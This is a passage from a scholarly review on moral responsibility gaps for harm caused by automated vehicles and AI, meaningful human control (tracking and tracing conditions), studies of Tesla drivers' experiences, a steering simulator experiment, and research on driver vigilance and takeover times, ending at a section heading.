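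They also argue that culpability gaps are older than machine learning. Large organisations have long produced what political theorists call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Suppose the taxi's software had learned nothing, and a programmer had instead written a rule to ignore faint double images because reflections kept making the taxis brake. The lens team knew that the new lenses produced double images but did not know about the rule, and the programmer did not know about the lens problem. The taxi would still have hit the cyclist.

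Machine learning does make such a gap harder to prevent. A reviewer could have found the written rule by reading the code, but a learned behavior stored in a network's weights appears only when somebody runs the right test. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore describe AI as creating new versions of an old problem.

When many people are involved, it can also be hard to identify those who did something wrong. If five employees each skipped a minor check, all five would be at fault, but none would seem to deserve blame for the whole injury. Legal rules that require individual fault deal poorly with such small faults. The injured person may not even know whom to ask, particularly if the fault lies in data that several organisations have handled.

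*Uncovering the gap* (2025) goes further and argues that the responsibility gap from new AI systems reduces either to many hands, where the problem is tracing individual contributions, or to collective agency, the idea that a group can itself act and be responsible. The second option requires people to accept that an organisation can be responsible even when none of its members is. This is plausible for the version of the crash with the written rule, because two employees between them had all the necessary facts, and one could criticise the company for having no procedure that brought those facts together. It is less convincing for the original version, because nobody in the company knew what the software had learned, so blaming the company would require an argument that it should have looked harder. Jafari and Fallah (2026), in *Analyzing the Three Dimensions of the "Responsibility Gap"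 in Artificial Intelligence*, still connect the gap with the growing autonomy and complexity of the systems themselves. Both explanations seem partly right in the taxi case.

### Replies that find someone in control

Some philosophers reject Matthias's claim that nobody has enough control. Johannes Himmelreich, in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), argues that commanders control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The manager of a taxi fleet has comparable power and could have prevented the crash by keeping the taxi in the depot. But a motorist could also prevent every crash by never driving, and nobody thinks this alone makes the motorist blameworthy for an unforeseeable one. The manager also needed some way of knowing that the taxi should stay in the depot, so Himmelreich's reply addresses the lack of control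 but not the lack of foresight.

Sven Nyholm disputes that these machines act independently. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he describes automated cars and military robots as partners in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage, so responsibility should lie mainly with those humans. The taxi company would then be the senior partner, since it chose the taxi's goals, monitored its performance and could update or withdraw it. This view gives good guidance on who should explain the crash and correct the software, which is more than Matthias offers. It helps less with blame, because a supervisor is not culpable for a colleague's mistake that no supervisor could have anticipated. Nyholm claims only that there is much less room for responsibility gaps than many ethicists suppose, and one crash for which nobody is to blame would not contradict that.

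Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use a similar idea to narrow the culpability gap. They argue that a manager who puts a car on public roads, knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour, can be culpable for that decision even without foreseeing the particular crash. This undermines Matthias's argument wherever a company knows that its testing is inadequate. It does not apply to the taxi company if its tests were adequate, so whether a culpability gap remains depends on what counts as sufficient prediction.

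### Replies that accept blameless harm

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI may leave some harm with nobody to blame, but deny that this is new or necessarily wrong. Bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts this. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the proposal, a society that adopts a risky technology must reduce the total risk and minimise the risk to each person involved. Developers must keep failures to a "tolerance level" as low as technology allows. If they do, any remaining harm for which nobody is culpable is morally acceptable.

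The second obligation makes this view different from simply counting deaths. Suppose driverless taxis saved many lives among people in cars but made cycling more dangerous. Someone who cared only about the total might approve of the taxis, but Simpson and Müller would also ask whether the company could have reduced the risk to cyclists. If it could not, and total risk had fallen, they hold that a cyclist harmed by one has suffered a misfortune that leaves no moral problem about blame.

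Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the disputed question. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but courts and lawmakers are still deciding what reasonable care means for AI. A threshold set by what technology allows would also give engineers much power to decide when nobody is to blame. They may honestly believe that they did everything possible while the public disagrees. Courts used to rely heavily on expert opinion in medical negligence cases, but they have tended to do so less because professional opinion can be biased or too conservative. The taxi case illustrates the difficulty because it stipulates that engineers had no reason to test the lenses and the software together. After a real crash, the company would probably be the one making that claim, and someone independent would have to check it.

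Peter Königs, who is also sceptical, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that believers in gaps have not made clear when gaps occur or why anyone should worry about them. Champagne replies in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This is convincing as a point about the word "gap", especially if a gap includes the sense that someone ought to be responsible, as Da Silva's definition suggests. But Königs could drop the word and ask what is still wrong once the company has paid the cyclist, explained the crash and corrected the software.

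Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that people who expect a legitimate excuse have less incentive to prevent harm. But in the taxi case only people who took care have that excuse, so the incentive should remain as long as someone checks who took care. The danger is greater when complexity prevents anyone from checking, because careless employees can then give the same excuse as careful ones.

### Replies that look beyond blame

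Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) rejects the idea that emerging technology creates gaps in responsibility. Tigard regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can include technological entities. In the taxi case, this might mean examining how the software reached its decision, correcting it, and withdrawing the taxi if the correction failed. These responses serve some purposes of blame, particularly preventing repetition, but they would do little for a cyclist who wants an apology, because software cannot regret what it did.

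Kiener keeps responsibility with humans but separates it from fault. On this account, a person is answerable for harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm. Kiener calls this "strict moral answerability" because the person need not have done anything wrong. Kiener models the idea on the philosopher Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own. It would be callous for the driver to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with them. The driver owes the parents an explanation and an acknowledgement, even if the driver can only say that they did their best and could not have stopped in time.

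To support this, Kiener borrows the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver fulfilled an obligation to guard against hitting pedestrians, but the child died anyway. Answering to the parents is part of the next best thing. Kiener regards this as the best explanation of what the driver owes, not as decisive proof.

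On this account, the taxi crash leaves too many responsible people rather than too few, which Kiener calls "responsibility abundance". The lens engineers, software team, testers and managers all contributed, and all had some duty to guard against collisions. Each of them owes the cyclist an answer, because sharing answerability does not divide it, although the obligation may be stronger for those who contributed more.

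Requiring an actual contribution has an odd consequence. Suppose the taxi also had a defective emergency brake, but something else caused the crash before the brake could play any part. On Kiener's account, the brake's designer would not be answerable for the crash, although an investigator would still want to question the designer because the same defect could injure another cyclist. Kiener's test identifies who owes the victim an answer, but it can leave out people whose explanations would be useful.

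Kiener acknowledges that abundance also creates a practical problem, because the cyclist cannot question hundreds of people, and choosing a few of them would be arbitrary and unfair. One solution is for somebody to volunteer. Kiener argued earlier that suitably placed people can make themselves responsible for harm by AI simply by declaring that they are. Critics objected that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener now replies that the responsibility already existed, and that the declaration permits others to hold the volunteer answerable without being unfair. If the taxi company's chief executive took responsibility, the cyclist would have one person to question, and the executive would have to find out what the engineers knew.

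Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing accept responsibility in advance, which they call "blank check" responsibility. A chief executive could do this before the company's first taxi entered service. The cyclist would then have someone willing to bear the consequences, but on Danaher's theory, being willing to accept punishment does not make a person deserve it. A volunteer can therefore close an accountability gap more convincingly than a retribution gap.

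Kiener partly anticipates this objection. He doubts that people who have a workable and fair way of answering to each other also need blame, unless an inquiry finds someone at fault. Kiener may be right about what a fair society needs, but Danaher's argument is about what injured people want, and some of them will still want punishment after a full and honest explanation.

### Benefit and misplaced control

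When nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, *Closing the Responsibility Gap* (2025) recommends allocating responsibility according to people's control over what made the outcome possible and the personal benefits they expected. This changes Matthias's first step, since a person would no longer need control over the harm itself. In the taxi case, the obvious candidates are the owners and senior managers, who chose to run the fleet and expected to profit. This seems a fair way to decide who should pay, but it is a weaker basis for blame, because profiting from a reasonable risk is not wrong. The rule would also have to specify how much control and benefit are enough, since the passenger who ordered the taxi started the trip and benefited from it too.

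Veluwenkamp, in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two more precise ones. An "epistemic responsibility gap" is difficulty in identifying who is to blame. A "control misalignment" exists when control is not where it should be. On the morning after the taxi crash, investigators would face an epistemic gap, because they could not yet tell whether anyone had been careless. A thorough inquiry could close it, even if it found that nobody had been. The inquiry might also find a control misalignment, for example that the lens engineers had no say over when the software team had to repeat its tests.

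The company could correct that by requiring new tests of the whole vehicle after any change to the cameras. It would also now know how the software treats double images. If it changed nothing and another taxi hit a cyclist at sunset a month later, the managers who kept the fleet running would have had control and foresight, and Matthias's argument would no longer excuse them.

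## Meaningful human control: tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

Engineers could try to prevent responsibility gaps by building vehicles that stay under human control even when nobody is steering, but to do that they need to know what such control consists of. It is usually called "meaningful human control", a term from the debate on autonomous weapons, in which the campaign group Article 36 and others demanded that humans remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. The demand won wide support before anyone had worked out what it required of a designer. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offered a definition and also applied it to cars.

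### From responsible people to responsible systems

The account of meaningful human control begins with a theory of when people are responsible for their own actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that a person is responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that in a broad enough range of circumstances the person would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. The process must also be the person's own, which means that they believe, based on evidence, that their decisions affect the world and that others may judge them for it.

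An agoraphobic who sees an injured stranger from the window may know they should help but find it almost impossible to go outside. Their decision process does not respond to a reason they accept, so they have an excuse. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not their own. Someone who makes an important decision by tossing a coin has no excuse, because they chose a process they knew was random.

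Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. On this view, a driver, the car's software and its warning displays belong to one decision-making system, which may also include engineers, road planners and lawmakers. They turn the two parts of guidance control into two conditions, both of which this larger system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

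The tracking condition requires the system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices and layers of software lie between people and the effects. The tracing condition requires at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and their role.

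The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. On the motorway, the system must register a van if one is standing in the lane and must not register one if the lane is empty. A system can give many correct answers and still fail to track the facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, and so would have mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf. Tracking also requires the system to act on people's reasons. A car that detected the van perfectly and drove into it would fail, because it would not have acted on anyone's reason to avoid the collision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require infallibility. They accept a "reasonable threshold" of reliability but do not say where it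 lies.

Philosophers already used tracing for people such as the drunk driver, whose responsibility goes back to an earlier decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to cases in which someone else made the earlier decision. They insist that one person must understand both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that its commanders will make the moral decisions, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. There is still a responsibility gap, even though the two groups together have all the necessary understanding.

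Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, describe the equivalent for cars. A carmaker knows the limits of its system and of the people who will supervise it, but makes its customers accept responsibility in the terms and conditions. A customer signs while badly overestimating what the car can do or how well they could take back control. The signature shows that the customer has accepted responsibility, but signing does not give them the carmaker's knowledge.

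### A hand on the wheel

On this account, direct physical control is not enough for meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow from earlier writers the example of a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on. This person is present and has a causal effect, but has too little information and too few options to be in meaningful control. A supervising driver with both hands on the wheel may be in a similar position if they don't know that the car ignores stationary vehicles. In the terms used earlier for overseers, the driver has causal power but lacks epistemic access.

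Direct control is not necessary either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine an automated vehicle that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. It may still be under meaningful human control if planners keep it away from them in a separate lane. Nobody on board has to operate the vehicle, because its route already reflects the planners' aim of protecting people outside it. The tracing condition would still require someone who knows why the lane must stay closed to cyclists and knows that people will hold them to account if it does not.

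Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that more automation can therefore mean more control. A car that slows down and stops when its driver no longer responds serves the driver's wish to arrive safely better than a car that keeps going until someone brakes. This sounds odd only if control means steering. The claim depends on the automation working, and a stop in the wrong place could create a new danger.

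Meaningful human control does not guarantee good behaviour. In one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's examples, a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war in order to carry out an unlawful attack. They hold that the weapon meets both conditions, since it does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly culpable. The example fits awkwardly with their definition of tracking, because the laws of war seem to be among the relevant moral reasons. They acknowledge that people who agree on the definition can still disagree about which norms are relevant, and therefore about whether a given system meets it.

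### From the brake pedal to the law

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio try to make that disagreement more manageable by ordering reasons. They draw on the traffic psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into planning a trip, carrying out manoeuvres and operating the controls, and on philosophers who distinguish intentions for the present from plans for later. They add the rules and values of a society, which also guide what individuals do.

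The result is a scale from proximal to distal reasons. A proximal reason is simple and close to the vehicle's behaviour, such as the intention to brake now. A distal reason, such as the plan to get home safely, is more complex and usually further away in time. It takes effect through more proximal reasons, such as decisions to turn, slow down or change lane. Drivers typically hold the proximal reasons, and the most distal include traffic laws, which express the reasons of a government or a society. The scale depends only on the order of the reasons, so a delay in transmission makes no difference. If someone on Earth decides that a vehicle on Mars should steer away from a crater, and it does so 14 minutes later, it is still responding to a proximal reason.

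They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla using the partial automation system Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The car would have slowed if its driver had braked, so it responded to the driver's proximal reasons as any ordinary car would. It did not respond to the driver's more distal wish to arrive safely. It failed to detect the lorry, and it had earlier failed to detect that the driver was not ready to intervene, although the driver had ignored several warnings and had not touched the controls for a long time. If it had detected this, it could have slowed gradually and stopped.

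Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also suggest a simple rule for conflicts. The car acts on a proximal reason only if it does not conflict with a more distal one, and among the reasons that remain it follows the most proximal. They illustrate the rule with two invented drivers:

- Lucy is driving home by hand in thick fog and intends to go straight on. She has not seen that a wrecked car is blocking her lane. Her car cuts the engine and swerves around the wreck.
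- John reaches the same place with the automation switched on. He knows that he has a duty to stop and help, but he is tired and wants to go home. When he grabs the wheel and accelerates, the car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and calls the emergency services. A voice tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help.

Lucy's case is fairly easy, because both reasons are hers and she would surely choose getting home safely over driving straight on. In John's case, the car enforces a legal duty against its own driver. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not advocate such cars, and they say that a different rule could give drivers more freedom and that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. John's case also shows how responsibility can move away from the driver. If another vehicle hit his car after it had pulled over, it would be unfair to blame John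 for where it stopped, and the people who wrote and approved the rule should be questioned instead.

A weakness of the rule is that the scale measures how distant a reason is, not how important it is. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver wants to cross a solid white line to avoid the child. The ban on crossing the line is more distal than the intention to swerve, so the rule would seem to favour the ban. The duty not to injure people is also distal and favours swerving, but the scale does not rank one general norm above another. The scale can help engineers list the reasons a car might have to respond to, but someone else has to decide which should take priority.

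Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, accept this and regard the choice of relevant people and reasons as a decision for society that nobody can or should standardise once and for all. That is a fair position for a philosophical theory, but a carmaker cannot release a car until someone has made the choice. If lawmakers do not make it, programmers will, possibly without noticing that it is a moral one.

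### Whether responsibility needs tracking

The word "reasons" is also ambiguous, since it can mean either what people actually want or what would justify the car's behaviour. John, for example, wanted to drive on, but the duty to help justified stopping. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) aims to resolve an ambiguity in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's framework so that designers can apply it more easily. Later researchers cite the paper for the second reading, in which reasons justify how a system ought to behave.

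On that reading, it is doubtful that responsibility requires tracking. The manager in the van case read test reports about missed stationary vehicles and released the software anyway. Tracking failed because the car did not respond to the most obvious moral reason on the road, yet the manager is clearly culpable. Conversely, a car might respond correctly to every relevant reason for years while nobody at the company understood why, and if it then made a mistake, there might be nobody to blame.

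Tracing is enough to explain the manager's blame, because the manager is culpable for deciding to release the software and their own judgement was working normally at the time. This also answers a defender of the tracking condition who might say that Fischer and Ravizza excuse people whose decision process does not respond to reasons, and that the car is part of the manager's process. Tracking matters more directly for a driver whose car does not respond to the brake pedal, because that failure removes the driver's control over the crash.

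Tracking therefore seems to do more to prevent harm than to identify who should answer for it. Preventing harm is still a good reason to require tracking, because a company that met only the tracing condition could always name someone responsible, but its cars might keep hitting vans.

### Design properties and a scoring method

Engineers need something more specific than the two conditions. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derived four properties from them in 2023. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) summarises these properties, and the table applies them to the van case.

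| Property | What it would require in the van case |
|---|---|
| The designers define a "moral operational design domain", which adds moral limits to the technical limits on where a system may run, and provide ways of keeping the system within it | The carmaker decides on which roads it is acceptable to rely on a supervising driver, and the car does not offer the system elsewhere |
| Humans and the system have compatible representations of each other, their surroundings and these limits | The driver knows that the system may miss a stopped van, and the system can tell whether the driver is watching |
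| Humans have enough ability and authority to control the outcome | The driver can brake in time, and the car obeys |
| The system's actions have an explicit link to at least one human who is aware of their responsibility | A particular person knew before the crash that they would have to answer for such a failure |

These are still broad, but engineers can work on some of them. An engineer can easily check whether the car obeys the brake pedal, but no specification can settle whether the driver would brake in time, which is an empirical question about human attention.

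In 2019, Simeon Calvert and colleagues devised a scoring method for tracing, the "evaluation cascade", which Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe. Assessors score each person or system involved out of five on four aspects: operational control, human involvement, understanding of the system, and understanding of one's own moral responsibility. They take the highest score for each aspect, and the lowest of these four is the final score, because strength in one aspect cannot make up for weakness in another. A car that can drive either manually or automatically received five for operational control and four for involvement, but two for each kind of understanding, so its final score was two.

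The scores depend on the assessors' judgement, so the exact figure matters less than where the weakness lies. The arithmetic also has a flaw, at least as Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe it. Suppose an engineer scores five for understanding the system and one for accepting responsibility, while a driver scores one for understanding and five for accepting responsibility. The highest score for each aspect is five, so the cascade shows no problem. But this is the divided knowledge that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call a responsibility gap. Taking each person's lower score, and then the highest of those, would be closer to their definition and would give a score of one in this example.

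Analyses of crashes find the same weakness in the driver's understanding. George and colleagues cite an evaluation of commercial systems which found that drivers often did not understand how well they or the system could react, while manufacturers frequently used disclaimers to distance themselves from responsibility. These drivers had a role that they could not properly fill. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio list several reasons to doubt that the driver in the 2016 Tesla crash met the tracing condition. The driver may have had no suitable training, may not have known how limited their ability to supervise the car was, and may have formed a false impression from the name "Autopilot". On that view, the driver was perhaps not fully responsible. Because nobody can now ask the driver, such an analysis can show that the role was badly designed more firmly than it can show what the driver understood.

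### What Tesla drivers reported

In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) at Delft University of Technology analysed 99 of 103 existing long interviews with people who had access to two of Tesla's partial automation systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. They searched the transcripts for passages in which drivers mentioned accelerating, braking, changing lane or keeping in lane together with safety or trust. They then judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

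In all 37 passages about feeling unsafe, the car had not done what the driver wanted, but the same was true of 13 of the 54 passages about feeling safe. Some drivers felt safe even when the car braked suddenly or too late, because they were ready to override it. One kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time to be able to do so. Feeling safe is therefore weak evidence of tracking, since it may come from the driver's own vigilance. The researchers also inferred the car's performance and the driver's feelings from the same few sentences, which probably makes the two look more closely related than they are.

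In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) examined four safety features in the same interviews. They checked whether drivers' accounts matched Tesla's description of each feature and whether the drivers felt safe. Blind spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance met both standards in more than 80 per cent of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Some drivers credited them with preventing a crash, but others described cars that missed debris on the motorway or braked for nothing. Those cars failed the two tests that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took from Nozick, because they either did not register a real obstacle or registered one that wasn't there.

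No driver spoke favourably of a feature that did not work as Tesla described. Some were also unhappy with features that worked as described but served Tesla's aims better than their own. One complained that the car braked hard for a vehicle turning 200 metres ahead, and another that it stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked cars.

Good tracking can also weaken tracing. One driver trusted the car to stay in its lane and so paid less attention to its position. The researchers count this as a success for tracking, because the feature worked and the driver was satisfied. Several drivers said the feature freed them to look further ahead, which may well be safer. But a driver who stops watching the lane is less ready to notice when the car leaves it.

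The study's test of tracing is less convincing. The researchers chose the driver as the accountable person because Tesla's instructions assign that role to the driver. They also took their criteria from Tesla's usage guidelines, so "knowledge" meant staying alert and keeping both hands on the wheel. A driver could meet these criteria without knowing anything about the system's limits, although that knowledge is the tracing condition's first requirement. Drivers followed the safety instructions inconsistently, and the results also varied with their confidence and the system in use. This is useful evidence about whether drivers follow instructions, but it doesn't show whether Tesla should have given them the role. The researchers recruited the drivers mainly through Tesla interest groups on social media, so the sample may have been unusually enthusiastic.

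### Two ways of sharing the steering

George and colleagues tried to connect what drivers feel with what they do. They put 24 people, aged 23 to 36 and mostly from the university, in a driving simulator with a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. Each person drove the same stretch of country road nine times, once manually and eight times with automation. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour, and the participants could only steer. They had to overtake slower vehicles with traffic coming towards them. At some point in every automated run, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, as if it had not detected the motorcycle.

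The automation shared the steering in two ways, each used in four runs. In "haptic shared control", the driver and the system pushed on the wheel at the same time, so the driver could feel how the system was steering and correct it continuously. In "traded control", the system stopped steering when the driver pushed hard enough, and gradually resumed after the driver had let go for more than a second.

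Participants reacted to the failures sooner under shared control, although some of this difference may come from the measurement, because George and colleagues detected the driver's response differently in the two modes. Participants also applied less peak force and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. In ratings after each run, shared control seemed to produce a stronger sense of control and of working together with the car, but the researchers had not predicted these differences and treat them as exploratory.

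George and colleagues predicted 15 links between drivers' ratings of how they felt and measures of how they drove, but they confirmed only one. The more the driver and the system pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood their intentions. Another link was significant but ran opposite to the prediction, with people who reacted later feeling more in control. They suggest that a late reaction needs a larger correction, which may feel more like control, but they did not test this.

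The one confirmed link calls for caution because the automation followed a prerecorded path and did not adapt to drivers, so it could not have understood them. Carefully tuning the forces in the steering wheel could make people feel understood by a system that tracks none of their reasons. George and colleagues accept that perceived control does not show that the conditions for meaningful human control are met. They present the results mainly as a trial of their method, because the sample was small and uniform, the simulated automation was simple, and nobody was in danger. The participants also knew that the system might fail, and someone who has driven for months without a failure is likely to behave differently.

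The experiment does not settle whether tracking and tracing are too vague to test. Researchers can test parts of them, for example by placing a stopped van on a test track and seeing whether the car slows, and can compare two designs, as George and colleagues did. They cannot yet certify that a car has enough meaningful human control, because nobody has set a pass mark. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe the conditions as matters of degree and say that determining how much control makes a person a suitable target for responsibility is beyond the scope of the theory. They also report that some influences, such as the effect of a society's values on the risk it accepts, cannot yet be put into equations. A regulator could still adopt the specific tests, but would have to choose and defend the thresholds.

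### Keeping operators feeling responsible

Participants in the simulator felt highly responsible under both kinds of steering. George and colleagues observe that telling people about their responsibility beforehand was enough to make them accept it, even though the system's limits may have made it harder to fulfil. A carmaker could therefore make its customers feel responsible just by telling them that they are, without making them any more capable.

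It is less clear whether the feeling of responsibility lasts. Lucas Suryana, who worked on both the interviews and the simulator study, defended the doctoral dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* in June 2026. One of the ten short propositions that accompany it for debate is that operators will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they "continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous" (Suryana, 2026). The proposition is not a measured result, but the simulator study offers it some support. Individual participants said they felt more responsible while overtaking and when they distrusted the system, and less responsible on a straight road or in light traffic.

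"Only" is probably too strong, since people can feel responsible for something they do not think is dangerous, such as a colleague's house keys. But if the proposition is even roughly right, then as a partially automated system improves, the drive will seem less hazardous and the driver will feel less responsible for the rare failure. A designer could keep drivers wary by making the car seem more dangerous than it is, but this would be deceptive and would remove much of the comfort that people pay for. It would also resemble the useless buttons that Faas and colleagues warned about.

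Suryana also concludes that researchers can observe some aspects of tracking in recorded driving behaviour but cannot infer tracing from behaviour alone. A driver who holds the wheel and looks ahead may understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for watching it, or may only be trying to stop the car's warnings. The recordings could look the same, so an investigator would have to find out separately what the driver knew.

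## Whether a driver can keep watch and take over in time

A driver may understand a system's limits, accept responsibility for watching it, and still miss a stopped van after an hour on the motorway. Judging whether the driver is at fault requires knowing how well ordinary people can supervise a machine that nearly always works, and how fast they can take over from it. Researchers have studied both questions in simulators, on test tracks and on public roads.

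### Why watching is harder than driving

Someone who steers by hand gets constant feedback. If they look away for too long, the car drifts, so they look back. A supervising driver can look away many times without consequence because the system keeps the car in its lane. Vigilance, the ability to keep noticing rare events, declines when little happens. The dissertation *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020) cites research going back to 1950 for the view that people supervise poorly and that nobody should expect them to stay vigilant for long.

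Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, write that when a machine does a task for a long time, people tend to pay less attention, become drowsy and eventually lose the skill through disuse. These people also tend to lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on well enough to decide what to do. A driver who looks up from a phone sees the road at once, but does not yet know whether the car behind is about to overtake.

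Greater reliability makes it harder for a driver to keep watch. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, by Banks, Shaw and Large, cites the design researcher Donald Norman's view that automation is most dangerous when it behaves consistently and reliably most of the time. A driver would keep watching a system that failed every ten minutes, but a system that fails once a year gives the driver months of evidence that watching is unnecessary. Researchers call the result overreliance or complacency.

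The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this kind of problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Victor, Tivesten and colleagues apply the idea to cars in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), arguing that as automation improves, drivers pay less attention and become less able to resume control. Lu credits Bainbridge with pointing out that taking over is one of the main tasks left to a person who supervises a machine. The driver therefore has to take over when the software cannot handle the situation, which is often when driving is hardest, and with less recent practice than a driver who never uses the system.

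Up to Level 3, the SAE definitions assume that a person can drive in an emergency as well as if they had been driving all along. In *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems*, Heikoop and Hagenzieker (2018) consider this assumption misplaced, because people who stop using a skill may have to work out consciously what they once did automatically. They base this on a literature review and admit that some of their estimates for Level 3 are guesswork. Loss of skill also probably takes months, whereas attention can fade within one journey.

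### The steps of a takeover

Suppose the user of a Level 3 car is reading a newspaper when the car issues a takeover request because of a stopped van. The user hears the chime, looks up, finds the van, checks the mirrors and decides whether to brake or change lane. They then put down the newspaper, take hold of the wheel and act. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) describes much the same sequence of perceiving, understanding, deciding, returning hands and feet to the controls, and steering or braking.

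Drivers do not always finish one step of taking over before starting the next. Lu cites an experiment in which drivers could grab the wheel quickly while their situation awareness was still impaired. Someone who looked only at how fast they grabbed it might wrongly think they were ready.

In a silent failure, the car gives no warning, so the driver has to notice unprompted that it is not doing what it should. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, distinguish a malfunction from a limitation the manufacturer has declared, such as an inability to detect certain objects. The two can look the same to the driver, because in both cases the car keeps driving.

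Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. On one drive, participants watched the road and read out message signs. On another, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the extra task, they took longer to regain control, left their lane more often and moved their eyes more erratically after the failure. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* reports another simulator study and concludes that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to recognise the danger by themselves. It recommends that cars warn drivers of a possible malfunction before entering a bend.

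That is a problem for partial automation, which gives drivers this task. A Level 3 user gets a signal to take over but may need longer to respond.

### How long takeovers take

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the request, or from the event on the road if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different experimental conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had no reason to hurry.

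To find out what lengthens a takeover, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. The table gives the average differences.

| Condition | Compared with | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the driver can only see | Warning with sound or vibration | 1.41 s (few studies) |
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | No handheld device | 1.33 s |
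| Eyes closed beforehand | Alert, with no other task | 1.19 s (few studies) |
| First takeover | Second takeover | 1.00 s |
| Other traffic nearby | No traffic | 0.49 s (few studies) |
| Looking at something hands-free | No other task | 0.29 s |

Drivers with more time probably use it to check the mirrors and settle into position, so a long takeover is not necessarily a bad one. In some of the studies, drivers reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. They suggest this may be because older drivers are more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

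Takeovers are probably slower in real life, for several reasons. Most of the experiments tested the same people more than once, whereas a motorist may go months between takeovers and so resemble a participant on the first attempt. Only five of the studies used a real car. The averages exclude participants who never reacted. Crashes depend on the slowest drivers rather than the average one, and a driver who is asleep may not respond within any reasonable time. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their results cannot establish how much warning is safe.

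Drivers also need time to drive well again after taking the wheel. According to Banks and colleagues, unhurried takeovers have lasted between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and drivers of partially automated cars can need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. They cite a finding that most errors happen in the seconds just after the takeover.

Lu measured how long people need to understand the traffic around them. Thirty-four participants watched traffic videos lasting 1 to 20 seconds, then placed the cars they had seen on a diagram. Their estimates of the number of cars improved with longer videos and levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds. In a second experiment, 32 participants watched videos in which a car ahead sometimes slowed to a stop, and had to choose whether to brake, swerve left or right, or do nothing. With nine seconds to look at a hazard, they chose correctly only 75 per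 cent of the time. Real drivers might need longer, because the participants were already looking at the screen and had no controls to reach for, but sounds and motion may also help real drivers.

### What a ten-second warning allows

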